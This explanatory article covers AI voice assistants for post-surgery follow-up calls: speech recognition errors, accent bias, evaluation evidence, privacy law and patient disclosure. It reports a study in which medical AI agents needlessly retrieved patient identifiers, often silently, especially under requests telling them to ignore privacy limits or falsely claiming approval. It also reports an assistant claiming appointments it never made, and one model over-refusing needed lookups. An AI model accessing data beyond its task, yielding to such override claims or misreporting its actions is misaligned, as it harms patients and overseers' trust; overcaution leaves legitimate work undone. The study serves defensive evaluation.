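During the call, the assistant can read important items back to the patient. Mukherjee and colleagues describe how Polaris records details such as names, dates and medicines only after the patient confirms them. But repetition doesn't always correct errors. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that voice agents for telecoms and retail customers often misheard phone numbers given in the requested format, and that some couldn't recover a name even after the caller spelled it out. A hospital assistant may have the same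 trouble when it checks a patient's identity at the start of a call.

### Invented words, short answers and interruptions

Speech recognition can also transcribe words that nobody said. Many recognisers learn which words tend to follow others, and they may fill a gap in the sound with plausible words. In one noisy recording from Jiang, Guo and colleagues, a patient described an ache in the right ankle. The transcript added a question about blood in the stool and the statement "I take Metformin", a diabetes drug. An LLM that receives only this text can't distinguish the patient's words from the ones the recogniser added.

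Speech recognisers are particularly weak on short answers, which make up much of a follow-up call. Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Basics*, tested seven widely used recognisers. On English clips of fewer than six words, word error rates ranged from 38.7% to 73.9%, and transcripts contained invented content in 20.5% to 38.5% of clips. In one error, "no I can" became "no I can't".

Context can help a great deal. The recognisers in that test processed each clip alone, whereas an assistant that has just asked about calf pain can use the fact that the answer is likely to be yes or no. When Polaris receives a single word, a separate model compares it with similar-sounding words, such as "no" and "now" or "five" and "fine", and picks the one that best fits the conversation. Mukherjee and colleagues report that this reduced errors on single words from 2.4% to 0.2% and added a tenth of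 a second. The method can't help much when both words fit, as "five" and "nine" do when a patient is giving a pain score.

Interruptions can also lead to invented text. Cohn, Lanzi and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment*, note that voice systems with a fixed time for replies can cut off people who speak slowly, including people with dementia. The recogniser then receives only part of a sentence and may invent the rest. Tay and colleagues found invented content in 6.1% to 12.4% of English clips they had deliberately cut short. If a patient says "my calf is fine but" and stops for breath, the most important part of her answer may never reach the LLM. A longer wait would reduce the risk but slow down every call, so it makes more sense to lengthen the wait only for patients who need it.

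Noise between words may cause more errors than the phone line. Tay and colleagues found that simulating a mobile phone connection raised the average error rate for English conversation from 19.9% to 22.9%, while inserting short bursts of noise between fragments of speech raised it to 87.6%. The mobile connection affected Korean conversation much more, raising errors from 19.5% to 47.6%, so accuracy in English is a poor guide to accuracy in another language.

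### Whose speech gets misheard

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues, 2026) tested nine speech recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. All nine made the most errors with Black American speakers, even though everyone in that part of the test had read the same sentences. For Whisper large-v3, the difference between Black and white speakers was small enough to be due to chance. But with Indian accents, large-v3 got 19.0% of words wrong, compared with 17.6% for a much smaller and older version of Whisper. About half of large-v3's errors were words it had added. It transcribed "grow sea monkeys", for example, as "go and see what happens". A supplier's upgrade can therefore make the assistant less accurate for some patients even as its average accuracy improves.

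Silence widened some of the differences between accents. When the researchers inserted a silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, the small version of Whisper made about four times as many errors with African accents, while its results for Canadian accents barely changed. Patients often produce such silences when they stop to think or catch their breath.

Age affects speech recognition errors less than one might expect, at least in English. The table gives the range of error rates that Tay and colleagues found across seven recognisers. The Chinese rates are per character instead of per word.

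| Speakers | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| People with non-native or regional accents | 2.2–6.8% | 7.5–62.5% |
| Older adults | 0.2–2.9% | 18.6–52.6% |
| Children | 18.2–29.4% | 23.4–65.1% |

The good results for older English speakers came from an easier group than patients in their late seventies who have just had surgery, because the researchers counted anyone over 50 as older and removed poor recordings.

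Illness can affect transcription accuracy more than age does. Cohn and colleagues used two versions of Whisper to transcribe recordings of 83 older adults reading commands to Amazon's Alexa. Whisper made about 14 more errors per hundred words for people with dementia than for people without cognitive impairment, while mild impairment made no measurable difference. The larger version of Whisper narrowed the gap. The researchers left out people with severe impairment, some of whom had struggled to read the commands, so the software would probably do worse with them. They also cite earlier research showing lower accuracy for people with Parkinson's disease, Down's syndrome and dysarthria, a disorder that weakens or slurs speech.

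Some measured gaps may come from the test recordings rather than from the speakers. *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2026) examined Fair-Speech, the collection that Ginjala and colleagues used to compare ethnic groups. People aged 31 to 45 had higher error rates than every other age group, which is hard to explain by their voices and more likely reflects an unbalanced sample. The gap for Black speakers could be partly due to the same problem, even though it appeared in nine recognisers, because all nine were tested on the same recordings. But the gap is probably real, although its size is uncertain. Koenecke and colleagues had already found in 2020 that five commercial systems made about twice as many errors with Black speakers as with white speakers.

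WHO and the American guidance for hospitals both expect checks for bias, but neither specifies how to compare groups, and the choice of measure can change which speech recogniser looks better. Of the nine recognisers, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B made the fewest errors with Black speakers, at 8.45%, but had the widest relative gap because its error rate for white speakers was only 2.79%. An older recogniser, Wav2Vec2, had the narrowest gap between ethnic groups but got 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong.

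A hospital that looked only at the gap in error rates between groups would buy Wav2Vec2 and serve everyone badly. Ginjala and colleagues recommend reporting both the gap and each group's error rate. For red flags, the error rate of the worst-served group should come first, because a patient's safety depends on how often the assistant recognizes her words correctly. A wide gap is still a reason to demand improvement and to offer nurse calls to the patients it affects.

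### When the caller changes language

Many bilingual patients switch languages mid-call, often for numbers, medicines or insurance terms. A recogniser set up for one language may drop the foreign words or turn them into similar-sounding nonsense. Tay and colleagues tested recognisers on Chinese speech that included English words and found error rates from 7.2% to 33.7%. Deepgram's Nova 2 had the highest error rate and produced content that was not in the audio in 68.4% of the clips.

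Mukherjee and colleagues note that a speech recogniser may transcribe the Spanish "sí" as the English letter C or the word "see". They also report that general-purpose Arabic recognisers often get more than 30% of words wrong when transcribing the names of medicines. In response, Polaris keeps English, Spanish and Arabic ready throughout a call and uses a vote across several recognisers to identify Arabic drug names. The company describes a call about a heatwave that began in English and continued in Spanish after the patient said they spoke no English, which shows that the feature can work but not how reliably.

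The company has broader evidence that calls in a patient's own language can reach people whom health services often miss. In a campaign for bowel cancer screening, 18.2% of Spanish speakers agreed to take a home stool test, compared with 7.1% of English speakers. This suggests that voice assistants don't necessarily serve minorities worse, although the two groups may have differed in ways other than language, and some people who agreed to the test may not have completed it.

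### Advice that the patient hears once

Suppose the assistant understands the knee-replacement patient and correctly tells her to take one tablet every evening until the 14th and to avoid ibuprofen until then. She may be drowsy from painkillers and have no pen. With a leaflet she could check the date that night, but after a phone call she has to remember it. She and the assistant can also mishear each other, because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound much alike over a poor line.

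Fewer than half of the volunteers in the Oxford experiment on LLMs and medical scenarios chose the right course of action, even though they could reread their typed conversations. Patients are unlikely to do better with spoken advice. Briva-Iglesias (2026), in *Artificial intelligence language technologies in multilingual healthcare*, warns that fluent output is not necessarily clinically safe communication. A warm, confident voice may even make a confused patient less willing to say so.

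Nurses use a technique called teach-back, in which they ask patients to explain in their own words what they will do. It works better than asking "Do you understand?", to which most people politely answer yes. An LLM, unlike a fixed script, can compare a patient's free answer with the instructions, so it could use teach-back too. The hospital could also send the instructions by text message, if the patient can read them. The patient must also be able to act on the advice. For example, if she lives alone and can't drive, an assistant that tells her to go to the emergency department should also ask how she will get there.

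### How small losses add up

Assume, purely for illustration, that recognition captures the important words in 97% of calls and the LLM takes the right meaning from them in 98%. It then makes the right decision about advice or escalation in 95%, and the patient understands and can act on what she hears in 90%. If these steps succeed or fail independently, the share of calls in which all four succeed is

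0.97 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.81.

Nearly one call in five goes wrong, although no single step fails more than a tenth of the time. Raising speech recognition accuracy to 99% would increase the share of calls that succeed only slightly, to 83%, whereas raising patients' understanding from 90% to 97% would increase it to 88%.

In real calls the steps are unlikely to be independent, because a patient whom the assistant mishears may also struggle to follow its replies. If the failures overlapped as much as possible, all four steps would succeed in 90% of calls, but every failure would fall on the other 10%, perhaps calls with patients who speak the hospital's main language least well. If the failures never overlapped, all four steps would succeed in 80% of calls. Mistakes can also be fixed during a call, for instance when a patient corrects a drug name that the assistant reads back. Testing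 each component separately can't capture any of this, so testers need to follow whole calls, from the patient's first words to what she does afterwards.

Hussein (2026), in *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation*, proposes a framework for such tests. Its six domains apply readily to the knee-replacement call:

1. Recognition of speech with clinical consequences. Does the assistant hear "short of breath" from a breathless caller?
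2. Preservation of meaning. Does "the stairs finished me off" reach the nurse as possible breathlessness?
3. Local clinical grounding. Does the advice match this hospital's instructions on blood thinners?
4. Recognition of risk, and escalation that is feasible. Does the assistant spot the possible clot, and can a person take the call?
5. Understanding by ear, and ability to act. Does the patient know what to do, and can she do it?
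6. Governance, which runs through the other five. Who checks the results and can stop the calls?

Before testing, the hospital defines the intended use, clinicians agree which failures are critical, and the team decides what evidence each domain needs. Hussein then adds safety gates that are "non-compensatory", meaning a good result elsewhere can't make up for failing one. The framework sets no universal thresholds, because the right ones depend on the task and its risks.

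Hussein illustrates the gates with a hypothetical assistant that makes follow-up calls in Somali after surgery. It performs well on average but misses a red flag, which alone could prevent its deployment. An average would hide this problem. For example, if an assistant handled 99% of 900 English calls properly but only 70% of 100 Somali calls, its overall score would still be 96%.

Hussein calls the framework a conceptual proposal, not a validated standard, and says its domains, thresholds, feasibility and effect on patients all need study. One difficulty is deciding how strict to make the gates. An assistant that faces enough red flags will eventually miss one, as will a nurse, so a gate that allowed no misses would eventually block every assistant. Blocking the Somali-language assistant could also leave its patients with no call at all. A workable gate needs a stated limit on misses, enough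 red-flag cases in each language to test it, and a comparison with the care those patients would otherwise get.

### What tests of whole assistants have shown

Mukherjee and colleagues, who work for the developer Hippocratic AI, argue that only live calls reveal many of these failures, because curated test data leave out background voices, indirect answers, changes of language and bookings that never reached the scheduling system. They give examples from their own calls that medical exam questions would not have revealed. Patients mentioned symptoms in 2.74% of scheduling calls. One woman who wanted an appointment described several falls, a blow to the head and a painful hip, and the assistant passed her to a member of staff. An audit also found that the assistant had told patients about appointments it hadn't made in 0.49% of scheduling interactions. This rate fell to 0.13% with a check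 during the call.

Their argument is persuasive, but a failure that first appears in a live call has already affected a patient. The company also keeps the recordings, so outsiders can't check its findings. Developers can discover some of the same problems earlier by testing with real human speech. When Tay and colleagues tested Whisper on children's sentences, its error rate was 3.7% with a synthetic voice and 21.7% with real children. A supplier whose simulated patients all have synthetic voices may be testing against speech that is far too easy to recognize.

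Hippocratic AI's paper presents the largest body of evidence on any of these assistants. Its abstract reports more than 115 million live interactions but more than ten million patient calls, so an interaction is evidently not a whole call. More than 7,000 licensed clinicians have also played patients in over 500,000 test calls. One evaluation covered 306,965 of these role-played interactions with 6,527 clinicians, nearly all nurses. The clinicians flagged anything that worried them, the company's own nurses reviewed the flags, and physicians judged the complex cases. In the final version of the assistant, 99.58% of the advice was correct, 0.08% could have caused minor harm, and the reviewers found none that risked severe harm.

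Role-play on this scale is useful for finding common faults, and the company used it to correct them. But clinicians playing patients know which symptoms matter and how to describe them. A real patient may not connect her sore calf with the stairs. The process was also not independent, because company staff decided which concerns to escalate.

The company reports that 99.9% of the advice given in live calls was correct, and it classes all the remaining errors as harmless. The paper gives a figure of only 81.16% for human clinicians on equivalent tasks but doesn't explain how they were tested, so the comparison is weak evidence. It also reports that the share of calls escalated to staff fell from 3.4% to 0.77% between June and August 2025, which the company attributes to fewer needless escalations. Confirming this would require finding out what happened to the patients whose calls the assistant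 would previously have escalated.

Most of the company's results with real patients are about engagement and satisfaction. At WellSpan Health, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania and Maryland, the assistant held nearly two million conversations in 13 months. In one pilot there, 1,627 patients agreed to coaching before a colonoscopy. About 31% completed full conversations, and the 460 who rated how likely they were to recommend it gave an average score of 8.65 out of 10. People who hang up early rarely leave a score, and a high score doesn't show that the patient arrived better prepared. Averages can also hide uses that fail. In NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Hippocratic AI's Munjal Shah on Building Safe AI*, the company's chief executive describes a hospice project in which the assistant did not give families the emotional support they needed.

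Nurses gave another system similarly high ratings. In *Evaluating a Medical-Grade Voice AI for Patient and Caregiver Guidance*, nearly 1,000 American nurses played patients or caregivers in more than 20,000 conversations. They scored the assistant on clinical accuracy, empathy, clarity, appropriateness of advice and compliance with evidence, and over 97% of ratings were in the top category. The abstract concludes that the assistant is ready for wider use in support programmes run by drug companies, but it names neither the developer nor the funder. The conversations covered only 30 scenarios, an average of nearly 700 conversations each, so the large total is weak evidence of how the assistant handles unusual cases. The nurses also judged clarity with training that most patients lack. Their few criticisms concerned pacing and how the assistant ended calls, both of which might make it harder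 for a real patient to follow.

In VOICE-COVID-19-II, a randomised crossover trial from the COVID-19 pandemic, caregivers and patients with heart failure answered screening questions about exposure to the virus from both Amazon's Alexa and a health worker. The two histories agreed 97.7% of the time. The protocol, by Oulousian, Chung and colleagues (2023), came from McGill University Health Centre and other Canadian institutions, not from Amazon. A direct comparison with staff is stronger evidence than a satisfaction score. But agreement can be high simply because most people answer no to most questions, and a short screening history is much simpler than an open conversation about recovery. A later analysis, *Impact of age and comorbid heart failure*, examined whether results differed for older or sicker participants, which the overall figure can't show.

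| Test | Who talked to the assistant | What it measured | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mukherjee and colleagues, test calls | Clinicians playing patients | Correctness and possible harm of advice | The developer |
| Mukherjee and colleagues, live calls | Patients | Audited errors, completed calls, satisfaction | The developer, with health systems |
| Nurse panel | Nurses playing patients or caregivers | Ratings of quality | Not named in the abstract |
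| VOICE-COVID-19-II | Patients and caregivers | Agreement with a health worker | Hospital and university researchers |
| Ellis and colleagues | Patients after cataract surgery, and people in mock appointments | Clinical effect of transcription errors | The developer, with the University of York |

None of these tests measured whether the calls made patients healthier. RecovryAI's trial is newer and closer to the running example, but it mainly measures agreement with surgeons. Adams and colleagues argue that assistants for high-risk tasks, such as recommending treatment, will need randomised trials that assess patients' health and safety.

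To test the knee-replacement assistant, a hospital could randomly assign patients to calls from the assistant or a nurse and record how long each group waited for treatment after a complication began. Clots are too rare for a single hospital to compare the groups reliably, so several would need to take part. They would also have to include patients who speak other languages and patients with speech disorders, and decide in advance how many of each to recruit.

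## What do the rules require for a patient's words and voice?

A hospital can investigate misheard words and missed red flags only if it keeps some record of its calls. Those records are sensitive, and they hold much more than the few sentences that reach the nurse. One call to the knee-replacement patient can create or expose six kinds of data:

- audio, which captures her voice, her breathing and anyone else in the room;
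- a transcript, including any words that the speech recogniser misheard or invented;
- a summary or form for the nurse;
- voice characteristics, meaning measurements that software takes from the sound, such as the length of her pauses or a voiceprint that could identify her;
- logs of the time, the number dialled and the commands that the model sent to other software;
- whatever the assistant looks up in her health record, which may go well beyond her knee.

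The hospital, the supplier, the speech recognition firm, the LLM's developer and the telephone company may each hold a copy of some of the patient's words or voice. If the hospital deletes its recording, the other copies remain unless a contract or a law requires those companies to delete theirs.

### What WHO and the World Medical Association ask for

Both organisations want to limit the use of data to the stated purpose for which it was collected. WHO says that any further processing needs its own legal basis, because nobody can assume that a new use is compatible with the original one. If the patient answers questions so that the hospital can check her recovery, the supplier can't treat her answers as permission to train its next model. The World Medical Association applies its safeguards for clinicians' data to patients' data as well. These safeguards include separate ethical review and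 consent for secondary uses such as commercial analytics.

The two documents are less strict about how much data to collect. The World Medical Association asks organisations to minimise and anonymise patients' data "where feasible". WHO warns that a developer may break data protection law by keeping sensitive data longer than minimisation rules allow, but it doesn't suggest a time limit.

The World Medical Association requires security safeguards and wants independent oversight, for example from a data protection officer, an ethics committee or periodic outside audits. Organisations must disclose breaches and remedy them. To explain why this matters for language models in particular, WHO notes that one model mistakenly showed users other people's chat histories, and that many large companies, including some that sell LLMs, forbid their own staff to use them for fear of leaks.

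The World Medical Association says patients may ask for their data to be removed from AI systems where this is "feasible and legally permissible". It also says that if patients can't refuse AI because it is built into the service, their data must remain "anonymous and non-traceable". An assistant that phones a named patient about her own wound can't work with anonymous data, so a hospital that wants to follow the association's statement has to let her choose a call from a nurse instead.

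According to WHO, more than 150 countries have data protection laws, which make many of these requests legal duties. Most of the laws are older than generative AI, and WHO suspects that some regulators will hesitate to apply them to it.

### When HIPAA applies in the United States

HIPAA covers health insurers, most hospitals and clinics, and their business associates, which are companies that handle identifiable patient information for them. When a hospital pays a supplier to phone its patients, the supplier is a business associate. The recordings and transcripts of these calls are protected health information, HIPAA's term for identifiable information about a person's health, care or payment for care.

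The hospital and the supplier must sign a business associate agreement before the supplier receives any of this information. The agreement limits what the supplier may do with the information and requires the supplier to protect it, report breaches, and return or destroy it when the contract ends, if feasible. The supplier needs matching commitments from any subcontractor that handles the information, possibly including the speech recognition firm and the LLM's developer. A telephone company needs an agreement if it stores recordings, but not if it only carries the call.

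A signed agreement is not evidence that the assistant is secure. A hospital should also check whether the agreement lets the supplier keep calls after removing identifiers from them. HIPAA does not protect information once its identifiers have been removed by an approved method, so this clause could let the supplier train models on patients' conversations without asking the patients.

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard also requires hospitals and business associates to make "reasonable efforts" to limit the information they use, disclose or request to what they need for the purpose, according to the rule's text as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*. The standard does not apply when one clinician asks another for information to treat a patient. HHS, the American health department, says it does apply to uses for treatment within a hospital. But the hospital decides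 which roles need which information and may give treating staff access to entire records.

The standard doesn't settle whether an assistant should have the same access as a nurse. A hospital could define a narrower role for it. A follow-up call requires the date of the operation, the list of medicines and the discharge instructions, but not the patient's psychiatric history.

HIPAA generally does not apply if the patient downloads a recovery app herself and the company that runs it isn't working for her hospital or insurer. Her legal protection can therefore differ even when she asks the same LLM the same questions. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can act against the company if it deceives users or treats them unfairly. Under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, many health apps must also tell users and the agency when someone obtains identifiable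 health information without the users' authorisation, including when the company itself shared it. The FTC first enforced the rule in 2023, against GoodRx, a medicine discount service that had passed users' health information to advertising companies.

In 2023, Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle FTC charges that it had kept children's Alexa voice recordings indefinitely and failed to honour parents' requests to delete them. The case relied partly on a law that protects children, so it doesn't set a limit on how long companies can keep adults' recordings.

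State laws fill some of the gaps. Washington's My Health My Data Act requires companies outside HIPAA to get consent before collecting health data that isn't needed for a service the consumer requested. It also gives consumers the right to have their data deleted and to sue over violations. HIPAA gives patients a right to see their information and ask for corrections, but no general right to deletion. It may therefore be easier for an app user in Washington to erase a conversation about her knee than for a patient whose hospital made the call.

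### Health data and impact assessments under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to both the hospital and an app company. It treats the patient's answers about her wound as data concerning health, which an organisation may process only if it has both an ordinary legal basis and a specific exception for sensitive data. Explicit consent is one exception. Another covers health care provided by professionals who are bound to secrecy, so the hospital might not need her consent under the GDPR to use her answers in her care. Permission to phone her or record the call can depend on other laws.

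The hospital is normally the "controller", which decides why and how to use the data, and the supplier is a "processor", which follows the hospital's instructions under a contract. If the supplier uses the calls for its own purpose, such as improving its product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use and needs its own legal basis and exception.

A controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, and the GDPR gives large-scale use of health data as an example. In the assessment, the controller describes the processing, judges whether it is necessary and proportionate, identifies the risks to people and sets out measures to reduce them. If a high risk remains, the controller must consult the regulator before going ahead.

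For the knee-replacement assistant, the hospital would ask whether it needs to keep audio, who might overhear the call and what could happen if a false statement entered the patient's record. The assessment that WHO asks developers to make can't replace the hospital's, because the developer doesn't know who will open the recordings or how the nurses will use the summaries.

The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased, but a hospital can refuse if the law requires it to keep medical records or if it needs the data to defend a legal claim.

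### When a voice recording counts as biometric data

The GDPR defines biometric data as data produced by "specific technical processing" of a person's physical or behavioural traits that allow or confirm their unique identification. It gives these data special protection when an organisation uses them to identify someone. Matching a patient's voice against a stored voiceprint meets that test, but transcribing her speech doesn't. The European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, calls voice data "inherently biometric" in its 2021 guidelines on voice assistants, but it also ties the special protection to identification.

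Whether an ordinary recording counts as biometric data matters little to a hospital, because a conversation about a wound is already sensitive health data. The classification matters more when software derives new information from the recording. Some systems build a temporary voiceprint to separate the patient's voice from her daughter's, and a supplier may not mention this if the hospital asks only whether the system "uses biometrics". Software that infers breathlessness or Parkinson's disease from the sound of a voice produces new health data even if it identifies nobody.

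American law also distinguishes voiceprints from recordings. Illinois requires companies to get a written release before they collect a voiceprint and lets people sue over violations, but its law excludes information collected from patients in a health care setting. Under the simpler of HIPAA's two methods for de-identifying data, an organisation must remove 18 kinds of identifier, including voiceprints.

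### Looking at records without revealing them

An assistant can also invade a patient's privacy without saying anything improper. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often medical AI agents look up identifying details they don't need. The researchers created 100 artificial patient records with made-up identifiers, so that a program could search the agents' answers for those exact strings.

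Each agent could use three tools. Two returned clinical information and laboratory results without identifiers. The third, labelled restricted, returned the patient's name, date of birth, Social Security number and other identifiers. Five of the tasks, such as checking for drug interactions, did not require the restricted tool, while four others, such as confirming a date of birth, did.

The researchers also varied the agents' instructions and the wording of the requests. One set of instructions told the agent to gather everything it could. The other three ranged from no privacy rule to a strict policy modelled on HIPAA's standard. One request was plain, and six others pushed the agent towards a lookup, for instance by claiming an emergency, telling it to ignore privacy limits or falsely stating that every lookup had approval. Five models completed 374,000 trials in all.

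Lee and colleagues call it silent access when an agent retrieves identifiers but includes none of them in its answer. The table shows the results for tasks that required no identifiers, averaged over the three sets of instructions that did not encourage lookups.

| Model | Trials with a needless lookup | Trials with silent access |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
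| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

These averages overstate the problem in ordinary use, because six of the seven requests were attempts at persuasion. The first three models made needless lookups in 0.3 to 1.3% of trials when the request was plain, but in 43 to 76% when it claimed that every lookup had approval. A caller who confidently claims to have permission is therefore a realistic test for a phone assistant.

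Careless instructions can also cause needless lookups. When agents were instructed to gather all available information, the rate for the first three models ranged from 13.8% to 96.9%, and GPT-5.5's rose to 20.9%. A supplier could easily write a similar instruction, hoping to make its assistant well informed. The extra information didn't clearly improve the answers, which were about as complete without it.

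The strict policy reduced needless lookups by the first three models to between 1.3 and 6.7% of trials, and silent access occurred only when the request included an attempt to override the rules or a claim of approval. Privacy instructions can also make a model too cautious. Claude Opus 4.8 never made a needless lookup, but under the middle set of instructions it skipped 15.4% of the lookups its tasks required. A phone assistant with that fault might be unable to confirm who it was talking to.

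Checking each lookup before it ran worked better than instructions alone. Lee and colleagues compared three checks, none with access to the identifiers, on DeepSeek V4 Pro under the strict policy. All three cut silent access from 3.7% of trials to almost zero. When DeepSeek judged its own proposed lookups, it allowed 0.9% of the needless ones and blocked 1.3% of the necessary ones. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged them, it allowed none of the needless ones and blocked 0.6% of the necessary ones. A fixed rule based on task type made no mistakes, but only because it used the researchers' labels for which tasks required identifiers. The two models also received the criterion behind those labels, so they would probably do worse where the need for a lookup was debatable.

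Under the strict policy, between 48% and 93% of the needless lookups left no identifier in the answer, so a reviewer who read only the answers would have missed them. For example, a good answer about drug interactions contains no Social Security number, even if the model retrieved one. Supervisor models that check an assistant's draft replies would also miss these lookups. To find them, a hospital has to compare each lookup in the assistant's retrieval log with the task.

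The study used artificial records and tools that granted every request. Its standard was stricter than HIPAA's, so a lookup it classed as needless is not necessarily illegal. It counted only identifiers, so it doesn't show how often an agent reads clinical notes it has no need to see, which many patients would mind more.

### Technical protections and their limits

The knee-replacement assistant is easier to restrict than the agents in that study, because the hospital knows the task before the call begins. Ordinary software can fetch the few items the call requires and give the model no tool to retrieve anything else. Free text is the main difficulty, because a discharge letter that contains the blood thinner dose may also mention depression or HIV. The software should therefore extract the dose and pass only that to the model.

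Keeping patients' data for only a short time limits how much a thief or a curious employee can find. This works only if every company that handles the data follows the same limit and backups expire too. A hospital could delete its audio after a month and later discover that the speech recognition firm had kept a copy to improve its product.

Removing identifiers is harder for audio than for text. Software can find most names, dates and phone numbers in a transcript, though it may miss a remark such as "I'm the only vet in the village". Even if it bleeps out the same details in a recording, anyone who knows the patient can still recognise her voice. Disguising the voice can destroy the pauses and laboured breathing that an investigator needs to hear. WHO mentions an American company and hospital system that were trying to build a privacy-preserving language model, and reports doubts about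 the project because nobody could fully de-identify the data. Small data sets increase the risk of re-identification.

With local processing, the speech recogniser and the LLM run on the hospital's own computers or on the patient's device, so fewer companies receive the call. The hospital then has to secure and update the system itself, and it can only use models it can install, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-OSS-120b. Both made many needless lookups when Lee and colleagues tested them. The researchers did not run all five models under identical conditions, so this is a reason to test a local model's behaviour, not to rule it out.

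A contract can forbid the supplier and its subcontractors to train models on calls unless patients agree. The hospital needs to settle this before the first call, because a developer can delete a recording at any time but usually can't remove what a model has learned from it without retraining the model. A patient who withdraws her permission after training may be asking for something that isn't "feasible" in the World Medical Association's sense.

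### Checking who is on the line

HIPAA requires a hospital to verify a person's identity before it discloses protected health information to someone it doesn't know, but largely lets the hospital choose the method. When the assistant calls the number in a patient's record, a relative or a stranger who now has that number may answer. Until the assistant has confirmed that it is talking to the patient, it should give only the hospital's name and ask for her. Even mentioning the orthopaedic department reveals something about her health, and a voicemail message can too.

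The assistant should ask the patient to state her date of birth rather than read it out for her to confirm. Even then, the check is weak because relatives usually know the date. A code sent by text message proves only that the person has her phone. Matching her voice against a voiceprint is convenient, but it creates biometric data, and a cloned voice might pass. The hospital can ask for more proof when more is at stake, such as for a discussion of test results rather than a reminder about exercises.

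Patients must also be able to check that the call is from the hospital, because a fraudster could make the same call to collect dates of birth. Before patients go home, the hospital can tell them when to expect the call. It can also let them hang up and ring back on its published number.

An identity check should never delay help. If someone says "she can't breathe" before the assistant has confirmed who is speaking, it should tell the person to call an ambulance and alert the nurse. That advice reveals nothing from the patient's record. If a patient fails the check because the software keeps mishearing her date of birth, a member of staff should take over after two or three attempts.

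### Should the hospital delete its recordings?

Once a recording is deleted, it can't be leaked or reused. Call recordings also contain the voices of relatives who never agreed to take part, and patients may be less frank if they know the hospital keeps every word. Lewis (2026), in *Before AI scribes become mandatory, medicine should look at the black box*, calls for rules on privacy and on control over recordings before AI note-taking in consultations becomes compulsory.

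But deletion can destroy the evidence of a mistake. ITU (2022), the United Nations telecommunications agency, says in its account of WHO's six principles that it must be possible to audit an AI system "if something goes wrong".

SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a test consultation in which a clinician suggested a rigid thumb splint and then chose a wrist brace instead. The AI note-taker recorded that the clinician had applied the splint. A transcript is enough to expose this error because it includes the change of mind, but checking the transcript itself requires the audio. Suppose the knee-replacement patient is admitted with a clot and insists that she told the assistant she was short of breath, but the transcript reads "I'm not short of breath". Only the audio can show what she said, so deleting it would protect the hospital and the supplier more than the patient.

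How long it makes sense to keep audio depends on how long mistakes take to be discovered. The risk of a clot stays raised for about three months after a knee replacement, so a hospital that deleted audio after a week would often lose the evidence before anyone knew to look for it. Keeping audio for three months exposes thousands of patients whose calls went well to some risk of a leak. The hospital can reduce that risk by encrypting the recordings and letting staff open one only for a stated reason. There is much less reason to keep audio from an assistant that only plays fixed reminders, since it makes no decisions based on what the patient says.

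### From the call to deletion

Under such a policy, the software fetches the patient's name, phone number, date of birth, operation date, medicines and discharge instructions shortly before the call. The assistant confirms her identity and asks its questions. The companies that provide the speech recogniser and the LLM process her words under contracts that forbid them to keep the call or train on it. When she mentions her calf and her breathing, the assistant transfers the call to the nurse, along with a summary and the relevant part of the transcript.

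The table shows how long the hospital might then keep each kind of data. The periods are examples, because neither HIPAA nor the GDPR sets a fixed retention period for such recordings.

| Data | Why the hospital keeps it | When it deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Working copy of details from her record | To conduct the call | When the call ends |
| Voice measurements | No reason in this design | The software doesn't create a voiceprint |
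| Audio and full transcript | To investigate errors | Three months after the operation |
| Summary and the nurse's notes | Part of her medical record | When the law on medical records allows |
| Log of lookups and commands | To audit access | After several years, with as few personal details as possible |

If the patient complains or is admitted with a clot, the hospital keeps the audio and transcripts of her calls until it finishes investigating. She should also be able to get a copy of the recording, since ITU says data protection laws should make it easy for people to see and share their own health data. After the three months, the hospital deletes the audio and transcript and has the supplier confirm in writing that it and its subcontractors have done the same. Backup copies may last a few weeks longer, until the next routine backup overwrites them.

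## What must patients be told, and what must they agree to?

A hospital could ask a patient to accept its voice assistant with a single tick box, but that one "yes" would have to cover five different things:

- knowing that the speaker is an AI, which takes information and no agreement;
- agreeing to receive the call;
- agreeing to a recording of it;
- agreeing to what the hospital and its suppliers do with the data;
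- agreeing to care in which an AI takes part.

The knee-replacement patient might welcome the call, object to the recording and want a nurse to judge her symptoms.

### Knowing that the speaker is an AI

WHO wants users to know when a machine has produced what they read or hear. Liu and Liu want developers to disclose a system's role as well as the fact that it isn't human, because people may mistake a friendly conversation for clinical supervision. If the assistant says only "I'm an AI", the knee-replacement patient won't know whether a nurse will see her answers.

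A California law, reproduced in AGORA's *California Assembly Bill 3030 (2024)*, sets rules for hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to communicate with patients about their health. In an audio conversation, the patient must hear a disclaimer at the start and again at the end. The communication must also explain how to reach a human.

The law exempts messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed. An assistant that composes its sentences during the call can't use this exemption, because nobody reviews them before the patient hears them. The law also exempts scheduling, billing and other administrative matters, but a booking assistant shouldn't rely on this, because patients sometimes mention symptoms while booking, when it is too late to give a disclaimer at the start of the call. An assistant that escalates a call should give its closing disclaimer before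 the transfer.

Since January 2026, California has also forbidden anyone to use AI to give health advice while letting people believe that it comes from a licensed professional, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory AB 489*. Calling an assistant "Nurse Emma" would clearly break this rule, and "Emma from the nursing team" might too.

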